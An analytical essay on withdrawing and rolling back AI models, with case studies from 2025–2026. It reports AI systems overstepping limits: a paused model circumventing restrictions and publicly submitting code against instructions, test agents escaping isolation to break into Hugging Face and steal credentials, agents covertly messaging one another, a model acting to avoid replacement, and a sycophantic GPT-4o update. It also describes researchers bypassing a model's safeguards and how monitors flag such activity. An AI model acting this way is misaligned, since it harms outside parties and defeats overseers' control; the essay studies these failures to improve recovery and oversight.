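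Code has the advantage of being readable, so reviewers can inspect whatever the withdrawn model wrote, or replace it. They still have to find it, and bad code may already have affected the data it processed. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the instruction to skip certificate checks survived in later versions because nobody was looking for it.

A useful record should identify the model version that produced each example, grade or piece of code, and every item used in each training run. The developer can then start from a withdrawn model and trace its descendants. The number of descendants can grow quickly. If every model, old or new, supplies data to two new ones each month, a faulty model has 2 descendants after one month and 26 after three.

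Researchers who study AI agents have reached similar conclusions about memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that recovery from an unsafe state cover everything derived from that state, including summaries of the original memory, and that developers test the system again after the rollback. It acknowledges that existing studies motivate this requirement but don't prove it. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory offered any rollback mechanism. It argues that the links between causes and effects have to be recorded when the agent acts, since untraced effects can't be rolled back.

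Tracing has limits even with good records. The expense of retraining every descendant could far exceed the harm from the original fault, so a developer would have to decide which ones to retrain. Tang and colleagues' results suggest starting with descendants that share the withdrawn model's base and got much of their training data from it. For the others, testing with several different prompts might be enough. If other companies have trained models on the withdrawn model's answers, some descendants will also be outside the developer's control.

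This narrows the earlier case for pre-authorizing training runs. A run that writes a new file and has no outside effects is easy to undo only while the new model's outputs stay out of other models. Once those outputs enter another training run, the original run becomes harder to undo, even if no customer has used the model. A standing approval for experimental training could therefore require the developer to quarantine the model's outputs until somebody approves their use.

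### Keeping the old weights

Restoration also requires that someone kept the checkpoint. Deleting the last copy is irreversible, because retraining with the same data and settings would be expensive and probably wouldn't reproduce exactly the same weights. By the break-even test, the deletion needs little attention if the model was an unremarkable experiment, but a human should decide if the model is the only version known to lack a serious fault. An agent cleaning up storage could remove the company's ability to roll back while appearing to do routine maintenance.

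In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It made the commitment so that it isn't "irreversibly closing any doors". The company calls this a small, low-cost step, which is consistent with the storage arithmetic.

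Anthropic's reasons for preserving old models' weights go beyond recovery from faults. Some users prefer particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and the models might have morally relevant preferences. Anthropic also had a safety concern, because Claude Opus 4 took misaligned actions in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it preserves their weights. A rollback also replaces a model, so a developer may need to consider how the model being withdrawn would respond.

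Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights covers less than a developer would need for rollback. It applies to models that were released or widely used inside the company, but not to the intermediate checkpoints from which a contaminated training run could resume. It also doesn't mention the prompts, tools and safeguards that make up a versioned bundle. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it fails.

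A developer can preserve a model without keeping it in service. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept that model available because it was popular, but The Decoder reports that it made no similar commitment for future models. A developer that needs to switch back within minutes has to keep the previous version loaded on servers, or at least ready to load, which costs far more than storing a file.

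Keeping the old weights has its own drawback, since every stored copy could be stolen. If the old model is dangerous, for instance because it lacks later safeguards, the developer might be right to delete it. But deletion is permanent, so someone should first weigh the risk of theft against the loss of the ability to roll back.

### Evidence that is still missing

Developers could settle much of this by publishing two kinds of test, which none seems to have done yet. In one, engineers would restore a complete bundle that is six months or a year old, run it on a large set of saved requests, and compare the results with the originals, allowing for random variation. They would also report how long the restoration took and which parts were no longer compatible.

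The other would test the company's records. A small team would give an internal model a harmless, distinctive preference and let it produce data, grades and code as usual. After a few months, colleagues who didn't know the details would try to list every descendant from those records alone. The team could then check that list against its own log of where the outputs had gone, and examine the descendants' answers and internal activity for signs of the preference. If the colleagues found 95 of 100 descendants, the developer would learn what share a rollback was likely to miss and whether the missing five had inherited the preference.

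## How much a hosted deployment leaves behind when it is withdrawn

Withdrawing a hosted model is simpler than tracing its descendants, because the developer controls the servers and can end everyone's use of the faulty version at about the same time. But customers may have used it for days by then. The loss depends largely on how long they had it:

loss = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to restore) + residue

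Harm per hour is the average loss while the changed model is in service, so it rises with the number of users and how badly the fault affects each one. Detection runs from when the change takes effect until someone who can act on the fault recognizes it. The decision period ends when that person orders a withdrawal, and restoration ends when the last user is off the faulty version. The last term includes only losses that begin or continue after the switch, because the hourly harm already covers much of the residue.

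Suppose a fault causes one unit of loss per hour. The developer takes 60 hours to detect it, 10 to decide and 2 to restore the old version, and the residue is 8 units.

| Case | Hours to detect | Hours to decide | Hours to restore | Residue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| Instant switch | 60 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 78 |
| Decision in one hour | 60 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 71 |
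| Detection in six hours | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 26 |

An instant switch would barely reduce the loss here. Even combined with an instant decision, it would leave a loss of 68, above the earlier break-even loss of 50. Only faster detection would make this change a reasonable candidate for pre-authorization.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.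 The new version showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so a developer that gave standing approval to each one could have ended up with the same faulty model. Approval therefore has to cover the combination as well as the individual changes.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy.

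Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy before the release.

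OpenAI's A/B test may have failed because it rewarded sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which participants who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to return than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in OpenAI's test preferred the winning version and were more likely to come back to it every day. Running the same test on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

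Complaints began almost immediately after the release, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

OpenAI published days rather than exact hours, but rough figures suggest that the delay in recognizing the fault mattered more than the slow rollback. Suppose the release finished at noon on Friday, OpenAI recognized the fault at noon on Sunday, and the rollback ran from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday. If the prompt edit at midnight on Sunday night halved the harm, users faced 60 hours of full harm and 36 hours of half harm, equivalent to 78 hours of full harm. An instant rollback at noon on Monday would have saved the equivalent of 12 of those hours, while recognizing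 the fault 36 hours sooner and then acting at the same pace would have saved 36.

The rollback also restored a version with a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March update, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The benefit of a rollback depends on the version it restores, and a developer in a hurry may not have time to look for a better one.

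Restoring the March version did nothing for people who had already acted on the faulty model's answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, reports 500 million weekly users. If 300 million of them used the faulty version and one in a million made a serious decision because of it, such as quitting a job, stopping a treatment or breaking with a relative, that would be 300 people. The experiments on sycophantic advice also found that it made participants less willing to repair a conflict with someone. They didn't track what participants did afterward, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

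Researchers haven't established how much harm this update caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, but they don't attribute these cases to the four days in April. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives an example of the kind of harm that is possible. It alleges that GPT-4o advised a man with dizzy spells to stay at home and avoid much movement, and that a couple of weeks later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. This happened in July 2025, long after the rollback, so the April update can't have been responsible. But if the allegation is true, no later change to the model could have helped him.

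The episode doesn't clearly favour any of the three approval rules. A simple reversibility rule would have allowed the update, because it was a hosted change with a saved earlier version. A rule based on declared scope might have allowed it too, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it prominently. But OpenAI did review the update case by case, and the people in charge approved it despite their colleagues' doubts. OpenAI has since decided to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a release even when it can't measure them precisely.

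### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had much less time to decide when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It had released both on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared an underlying model, but Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

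Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that an export-control directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, barring access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that under these rules giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Because the order took effect at once and there was no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

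The removal was quick and affected customers who had no part in the dispute. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant since launch day, suspended it there on 12 June too and apologized. Steptoe warned firms against letting anything critical depend on a single model, because this one had disappeared without warning and indefinitely. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, though a refund wouldn't cover losses from a missed project deadline.

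Switching off a model therefore also does harm for every hour the model is unavailable, and this harm counts toward the residue. If being without Fable 5 did its users 0.5 units of harm an hour, the 19-day suspension did them 228 units of harm. The suspension was worthwhile only if leaving the model in service while Anthropic repaired the safeguards would have done more than 0.5 units of harm an hour.

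Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much harm Fable 5 added. The directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said its tests had found that several less capable models, including some of its own, could do the same, which would make the added harm close to zero. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Steptoe also reports that a group of security leaders wanted the controls lifted because the order had taken the best models away from defenders, while a Democratic senator shared the administration's concern about the models' reach into federal and financial systems.

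The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms from 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Access to Mythos 5 had already begun to return after the government approved it on 26 June for use by a set of US organizations.

The restored service differed from the one Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic announced no change to the weights, but it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests were sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, a limit Anthropic had planned to keep until 7 July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic later extended paid subscribers' access through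 12 July.

IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, reran its coding tests after the return. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score (for reorganizing existing code) from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these results, but a drop like this could happen without any change to the model itself.

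Anthropic kept adjusting the service afterwards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says an August update cut the number of biology-related requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the newest cybersecurity safeguards, introduced with the successor model, block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because Anthropic now lets that model look for software vulnerabilities. A customer who built a product on Fable 5 in its first three days could have had to adapt it several times before the autumn.

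### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended its own staff's access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a restriction blocked the model, it often kept looking for a workaround, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. It once submitted code publicly even though its instructions had ruled this out. Many of its steps looked acceptable individually, so controls that judged one action at a time missed their combined effect.

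OpenAI used the failures to write new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, can pause it, and prompts the user to look more closely. Users got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI acknowledges that the model won't always repeat its original behavior in a replay, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. The replay also covers only failures that someone had already noticed. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

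OpenAI paused the model and then fixed forward instead of rolling back. Suspending it probably caused far less disruption than suspending Fable 5, because only a limited group had access and no outside customer had built anything on it. OpenAI had added an alignment evaluation that could block a model before internal use by the time it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The company evidently no longer considers the ability to pause a model sufficient reason to start using it.

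### How quickly a monitor can raise the alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

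OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. If the activity causes one unit of harm an hour and pausing it takes six minutes, the harm after it surfaces is at most 1.1 units, provided both time limits are met. Pausing by default limits the time spent deciding, but causes some unnecessary interruptions.

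The figures leave out how long the monitor takes to flag a fault after it starts. If flagging it takes a minute, the total loss is still about 1.1, but if it takes three days, the loss is 73.1. The 30-minute alert is also a target, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often it meets it. The system covers tool use during training and evaluation of OpenAI's more capable models, and all tool use by Astra. It looks for things such as unauthorized access, data theft and destructive behaviour. A chatbot that flatters people does none of these, so the figures are of little help in estimating how soon OpenAI would notice another update like the one in April 2025.

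Monitoring of this kind adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If that computing power costs $10 million a month, the monitor costs about $2 million. To pay for itself, the monitor would have to catch one fault a month 40 hours sooner if the fault does $50,000 of harm an hour, but only one hour sooner if it does $2 million an hour. A developer may therefore do better to monitor its most dangerous models closely and look for cheaper ways to detect ordinary product faults.

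### Users who have come to rely on a model

Withdrawing a model can also harm people who have arranged their work or lives around it, even if the model has no new fault. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days that August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, such as running a creative business built around it, and about 27% described being attached to it as a companion. Roughly 6% described both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public may exaggerate or differ from those who don't, so these percentages don't apply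 to ChatGPT's users in general.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the reaction as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That may be true of many users, but it fits poorly with the posts about disrupted work. The distinction also has limited bearing on the formula, because distress is a loss whether or not the replacement is better.

Users' attachment can, however, make it harder to withdraw a model that should be withdrawn. The same paper cites a researcher who regards users' opposition to losing an emotionally attuned model as a safety concern in itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, and that a team including Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. By restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI reduced the harm caused by removing it but returned users to a model that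 was worse at detecting these problems.

OpenAI managed the final retirement more gradually. OpenAI (2026) said users had told it they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It changed the style of later models in response, then announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI gave business and education customers until 3 April for the customized chatbots they had built on it (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

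By January, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. If that is a share of the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, it amounts to about 800,000 people. The percentage may also understate demand, since the total presumably includes people on free plans who had no access to GPT-4o.

Some users lost a version they had no way to get back. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI had planned to publish a dated copy of the spring 2025 GPT-4o for software developers, which would have stayed fixed while the main version changed. OpenAI never published it, and removed the undated version from its developer service on 17 February 2026. The latest fixed copy dates from November 2024. OpenAI may well have kept the later weights, but this doesn't help a customer whose product depended on them.

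A developer can keep a rollback file ready for years, but switching back becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on the newer model. OpenAI withdrew the April update after about four days, when few people could have grown attached to its particular manner. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. Reliance can also form in three days if businesses adopt a model at launch, as happened with Fable 5.

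A withdrawn model leaves less behind when users get advance notice and a period in which both the old and new models are available. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which organizations can keep using selected older models while they adapt their work. This suits a planned retirement, but a developer can't give two weeks' notice before removing a dangerous fault.

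### Starting with a few users

A small first release reduces both the hourly harm and the residue. The fault in the table caused a loss of 80. If the developer had first given the new version to only 1% of users, the harm would have been 0.01 an hour and the residue 0.08. Even if detection had taken three times as long because fewer users could complain, the loss would have been 0.01 × (180 + 10 + 2) + 0.08, or 2, which is low enough for the developer to accept learning about the fault from use.

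This method can miss rare faults. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and a fault appears in one of every 10 million. A full release would produce ten cases a day, while a 1% release would produce one every ten days on average. A developer that widened access after a week would quite likely have seen none. The first stage therefore has to last longer to catch rare faults, and someone still has to recognize the case when it occurs.

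The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was already a small release. It limited the number of people exposed for a while but did not stop the update, because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the model. OpenAI later said it might add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback before a launch. Volunteers who enjoy testing software may not resemble the people most easily harmed by flattery, so their feedback would supplement a specific test for sycophancy but couldn't replace it.

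Developers can also release a model first to users they trust. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would first give Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group that included the US government and organizations protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos 5. Trusted testers are unlikely to misuse a model, which keeps the harm low but also means that a trial without incidents is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could use it.

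### The times developers would need to publish

The public accounts of these withdrawals omit most of the values the formula needs. OpenAI gave dates for the GPT-4o rollback but few exact times. Anthropic gave the minute the government's order arrived, but not the minute the last customer lost access. OpenAI gave no times for its internal pause.

For each withdrawal, a developer could publish when the change took effect, when the first evidence of a fault appeared, when someone with authority recognized it, when they decided to act and when the faulty version handled its last request. The first evidence should be dated separately because it may appear long before anyone recognizes what it means, as the complaints about GPT-4o did. The developer should also report how many people used the faulty version. The records should include minor withdrawals that never made the news, since the famous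 ones may not be typical.

With enough of these records, a developer could base a standing approval on measured times. Suppose 95% of its past withdrawals of a certain kind took no more than 60 hours from release to restoration, and the residue was usually about 8 units of harm. To keep the total loss below 50 units in nearly all such cases, the developer could pre-authorize only changes whose faults would do less than (50 − 8) / 60 = 0.7 units of harm an hour. If better monitoring reduced the 60 hours to 12, the limit would rise to 3.5.

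## Where rollback fails once effects reach other people

A limit based on withdrawal times makes sense only if most of the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model. But by then outsiders may have a copy of the weights, knowledge gained from the model, or damage to repair on their own systems. In those cases, most of the loss can remain even if the developer restores its own servers perfectly.

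### Published and stolen copies

Taking down a model's download page can't restore the earlier state unless everyone who has a copy helps, but it stops later downloads and warns companies not to build on the model.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the open-weights WizardLM-2 models and took them down within about a day, saying it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put copies back online. Microsoft could still run the missing test, but it could no longer keep the models from the public if they failed.

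A takedown works only if it comes before anyone reposts the files. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a one in 1,000 chance of reposting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 2% after 20 downloads and about 86% after 2,000. A popular model can pass 2,000 downloads quickly, so it may be too late for a takedown long before anyone finds a fault.

Theft also leaves a copy that the developer can't recall. A thief who keeps the weights secret spreads the ability less widely than publication would, but probably has worse intentions than the average downloader. The developer may also not learn of the theft for months. An approval rule can't cover the theft itself, because the developer never chose it, but it can cover changes that make theft easier, such as copying the weights to another data centre or giving more agents access to them. These changes look reversible because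 the developer can remove the access in seconds, but removing it won't recover copies made in the meantime.

Recalling a model is much easier when its weights have never left the company, but it still takes effort. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an internal research model whose agents had broken into another company's systems. Only a few employees had ever used the model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had locked down the weights of that model family by 23 July but had missed one checkpoint, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It also stopped training and running models derived from the withdrawn one, moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere.

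### A method that outsiders had already read

Useful knowledge can leave a company even when the model's weights do not. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had once gone against its instructions by submitting code, as pull request #287, to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model efficiently.

In the part of the contest described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), contestants all train the same 124-million-parameter model on the same data and try to reach a target score in as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

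OpenAI's model found an improvement it called PowerCool. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, and PowerCool does so according to a power law. For example, if the rate is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power 1.2, it is about 44% of its starting value halfway through the reduction, compared with 50% for a straight-line decline. A reader can remember an idea like this without copying any code.

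The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them in a pull request (#287) on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several contestants had already read it and used the method. Closing a pull request also leaves its contents readable on GitHub. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite #287.

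Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had assigned Opus and an OpenAI model to the contest using spare computing power, and the agents could read other people's pull requests. Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating the best human entry of 2,990, and credited #287 in its submission. An idea from OpenAI's internal test had thus reached another developer's model through a third company, without anyone at OpenAI choosing to share it.

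OpenAI had a record of the earlier state and controlled its own submission, but it could not restore that state because outsiders had seen the method before OpenAI withdrew it. The later entries are traceable only because contestants named their sources. Prime Intellect's post includes a thank-you note by Opus that lists nine other pull requests but not #287, so someone relying on the post would miss the connection. Prime Intellect also published the agents' notes and the logs of about 10,000 training runs, which may contain further traces of the method.

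The leak probably did little harm. The record fell by 140 steps, or just under 5%, across the six entries, but those entries combined many methods. Prime Intellect's settings for Opus's record include a learning-rate power of 1.2, which resembles PowerCool, but the company also mentions changing it to 1.0, which would be a straight line again. A commenter on *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*, a forum post about the contest, compares this kind of work to a hobbyist's improvements in growing a common bacterium and doubts that it would help well-funded companies. That seems right for most speedrun tricks, but the optimizer Muon is an exception. It came from an earlier part of the same contest, and developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

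By the break-even test, #287 was a permanent release that needed little review. The same sequence would have mattered far more if the model had posted a way to remove another model's safeguards.

### Learning from a hosted model's answers

A company can also acquire some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on the hosted model's answers. If the developer then withdraws the hosted model, the company can't collect more answers, but it keeps those it has. Restoration fails for the same reason as with #287, because outsiders already have what the developer would need to take back.

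In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

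Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in presenting their progress as copying. Its figures also measure how many answers the companies collected, which doesn't show how much ability they gained. The student in the letter-counting experiment, for example, acquired only part of its teacher's skill. Still, the speed of MiniMax's reported response suggests that competitors could collect training data from a faulty model within a day of its release.

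The rate at which a developer gives out answers therefore affects how long it has to reverse a hosted release. Suppose a competitor needs one million answers to copy a certain skill. At 50,000 answers a day, it would have them in 20 days. If account checks and usage limits cut this to 5,000 a day, it would need 200 days. The developer could withdraw the model at any point before then and keep most of the skill from spreading, assuming that partial collections are much less useful. However, the developer can't tell how long it has without an estimate of how many answers a competitor needs.

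### Damage to another company's systems

An AI agent with internet access can change other people's systems. The developer usually has no record of those systems' earlier state and no authority to restore them, so its own checkpoints cannot undo the changes.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped their isolated test environment and were looking for material that would help them pass the tests. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with a commercial version, also took part.

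The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, and within 13 hours of the first command they had administrator access to several clusters of machines. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describe some effects that could be undone much more fully than others.

| What the agents did | Available repair | What the repair could not undo |
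|---|---|---|
| Proposed a change to private code | Close the proposal and delete it before it took effect | Very little |
| Gained control of servers | Rebuild the affected machines | Staff time and disruption |
| Took passwords and access keys | Cancel and replace them | Anything the agents read while the keys worked |
| Downloaded four private code repositories | Secure or delete the copies that investigators find | The disclosure itself, and any copies they miss |
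| Put private test data in public datasets | Remove the public copies | Copies that other people had already made |

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and confirmed that its published software was clean. This limited the damage considerably, because a poisoned model could have harmed many users. The agents encrypted one archive of private test data before uploading it, so outsiders probably couldn't read it, but another agent copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. If test answers become public, future models may learn them in training, and the test's owners would have to write new questions.

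Hugging Face made most of these repairs itself. It closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside investigators and advised its users to replace their own access keys. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had acquired and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

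OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time, but nobody did, so the break-in went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent gain internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of security test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

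An earlier clean-up was also incomplete. The agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server. OpenAI erased these when it rebuilt the server in early July, but by 8 July agents had set up a new message board. The research model had trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Rebuilding the server therefore left the model's learned behaviour unchanged. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left by the earlier activity to regain administrator access. A complete rollback would have had to cover both the models and the systems they had altered.

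The agents also used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on the incident that they had only read information in two of the accounts, and had used a third to relay traffic and the fourth to store data. It said it would notify the services directly. OpenAI also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack and gave it access to models for cyber defence. This help is a form of compensation that may leave Hugging Face better protected than before, but it doesn't make the stolen data private again.

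### Telling the people affected

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. During misconfigured tests, its models had broken into three real organizations, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The model had put the package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. Removing a package from the library prevents new installations but doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. The owners of those machines have to delete it, replace any passwords it could have read and check for other changes.

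Someone has to tell those owners about the problem unless they discover it themselves. A developer could contact the owners of 15 systems individually, if it can identify them. If a package had run on 15,000 systems, some owners would probably never receive the warning.

A delay in telling the victim can make repair harder, as an Australian case illustrates. On 18 June 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the incident and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

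Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that OpenAI apologized in late September. The company had wanted to finish its investigation and give the affected agencies a detailed account, but said that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner". A full investigation reduces false alarms and confusion, but records can be lost while it continues. If an agency kept its access records for 60 days, it would have lost those from 18 June after 17 August, and a detailed account in September could not have restored them. A short warning in early August would have let the agency save the records while OpenAI continued to investigate.

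When a model harms outsiders, the loss calculation should include the time taken to notify them, as well as the time taken to detect the fault and withdraw the model. Suppose a stolen password causes one unit of harm an hour until its owner replaces it. If the developer waits ten days to tell the owner, the delay causes 240 units of harm, even if the developer switched off the model long before.

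### Effects that came before any release

Pull request #287, the Hugging Face intrusion and the Anthropic package all came from tests, before anyone had to decide whether to release the version involved. Even training can affect outsiders. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent used a stranger's exposed credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. The run had approved internet access, so the agent didn't have to escape from anything to reach another person's account.

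A rule that applies only at release would miss all of these cases. The earlier argument for pre-authorizing training runs assumed that they have no outside effects. For capable agents, the developer needs evidence of this before the run begins. The developer could cut off the network, test the isolation and monitor the agents, or it could have a person review the run first.

The incidents are also a problem for the rule that requires fresh evidence for each change. To gather that evidence, a developer may run a dangerous model with fewer safeguards, which is what led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal safeguards could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test by more than a factor of 100. But a test with every safeguard in place may not show what the model could do without them. Measuring the model's full ability therefore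 requires stronger isolation than running it normally, and the test itself may deserve case-by-case review.

### When equal abilities are already public

Developers who want to publish their weights can argue that permanence matters little if people can get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 when it said that less capable models could reproduce the reported attack. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If so, a developer that publishes a leading model can't take it back, but an equally capable open model would have appeared about four months later anyway. On this argument, the developer is responsible only for bringing the harm forward by about four months.

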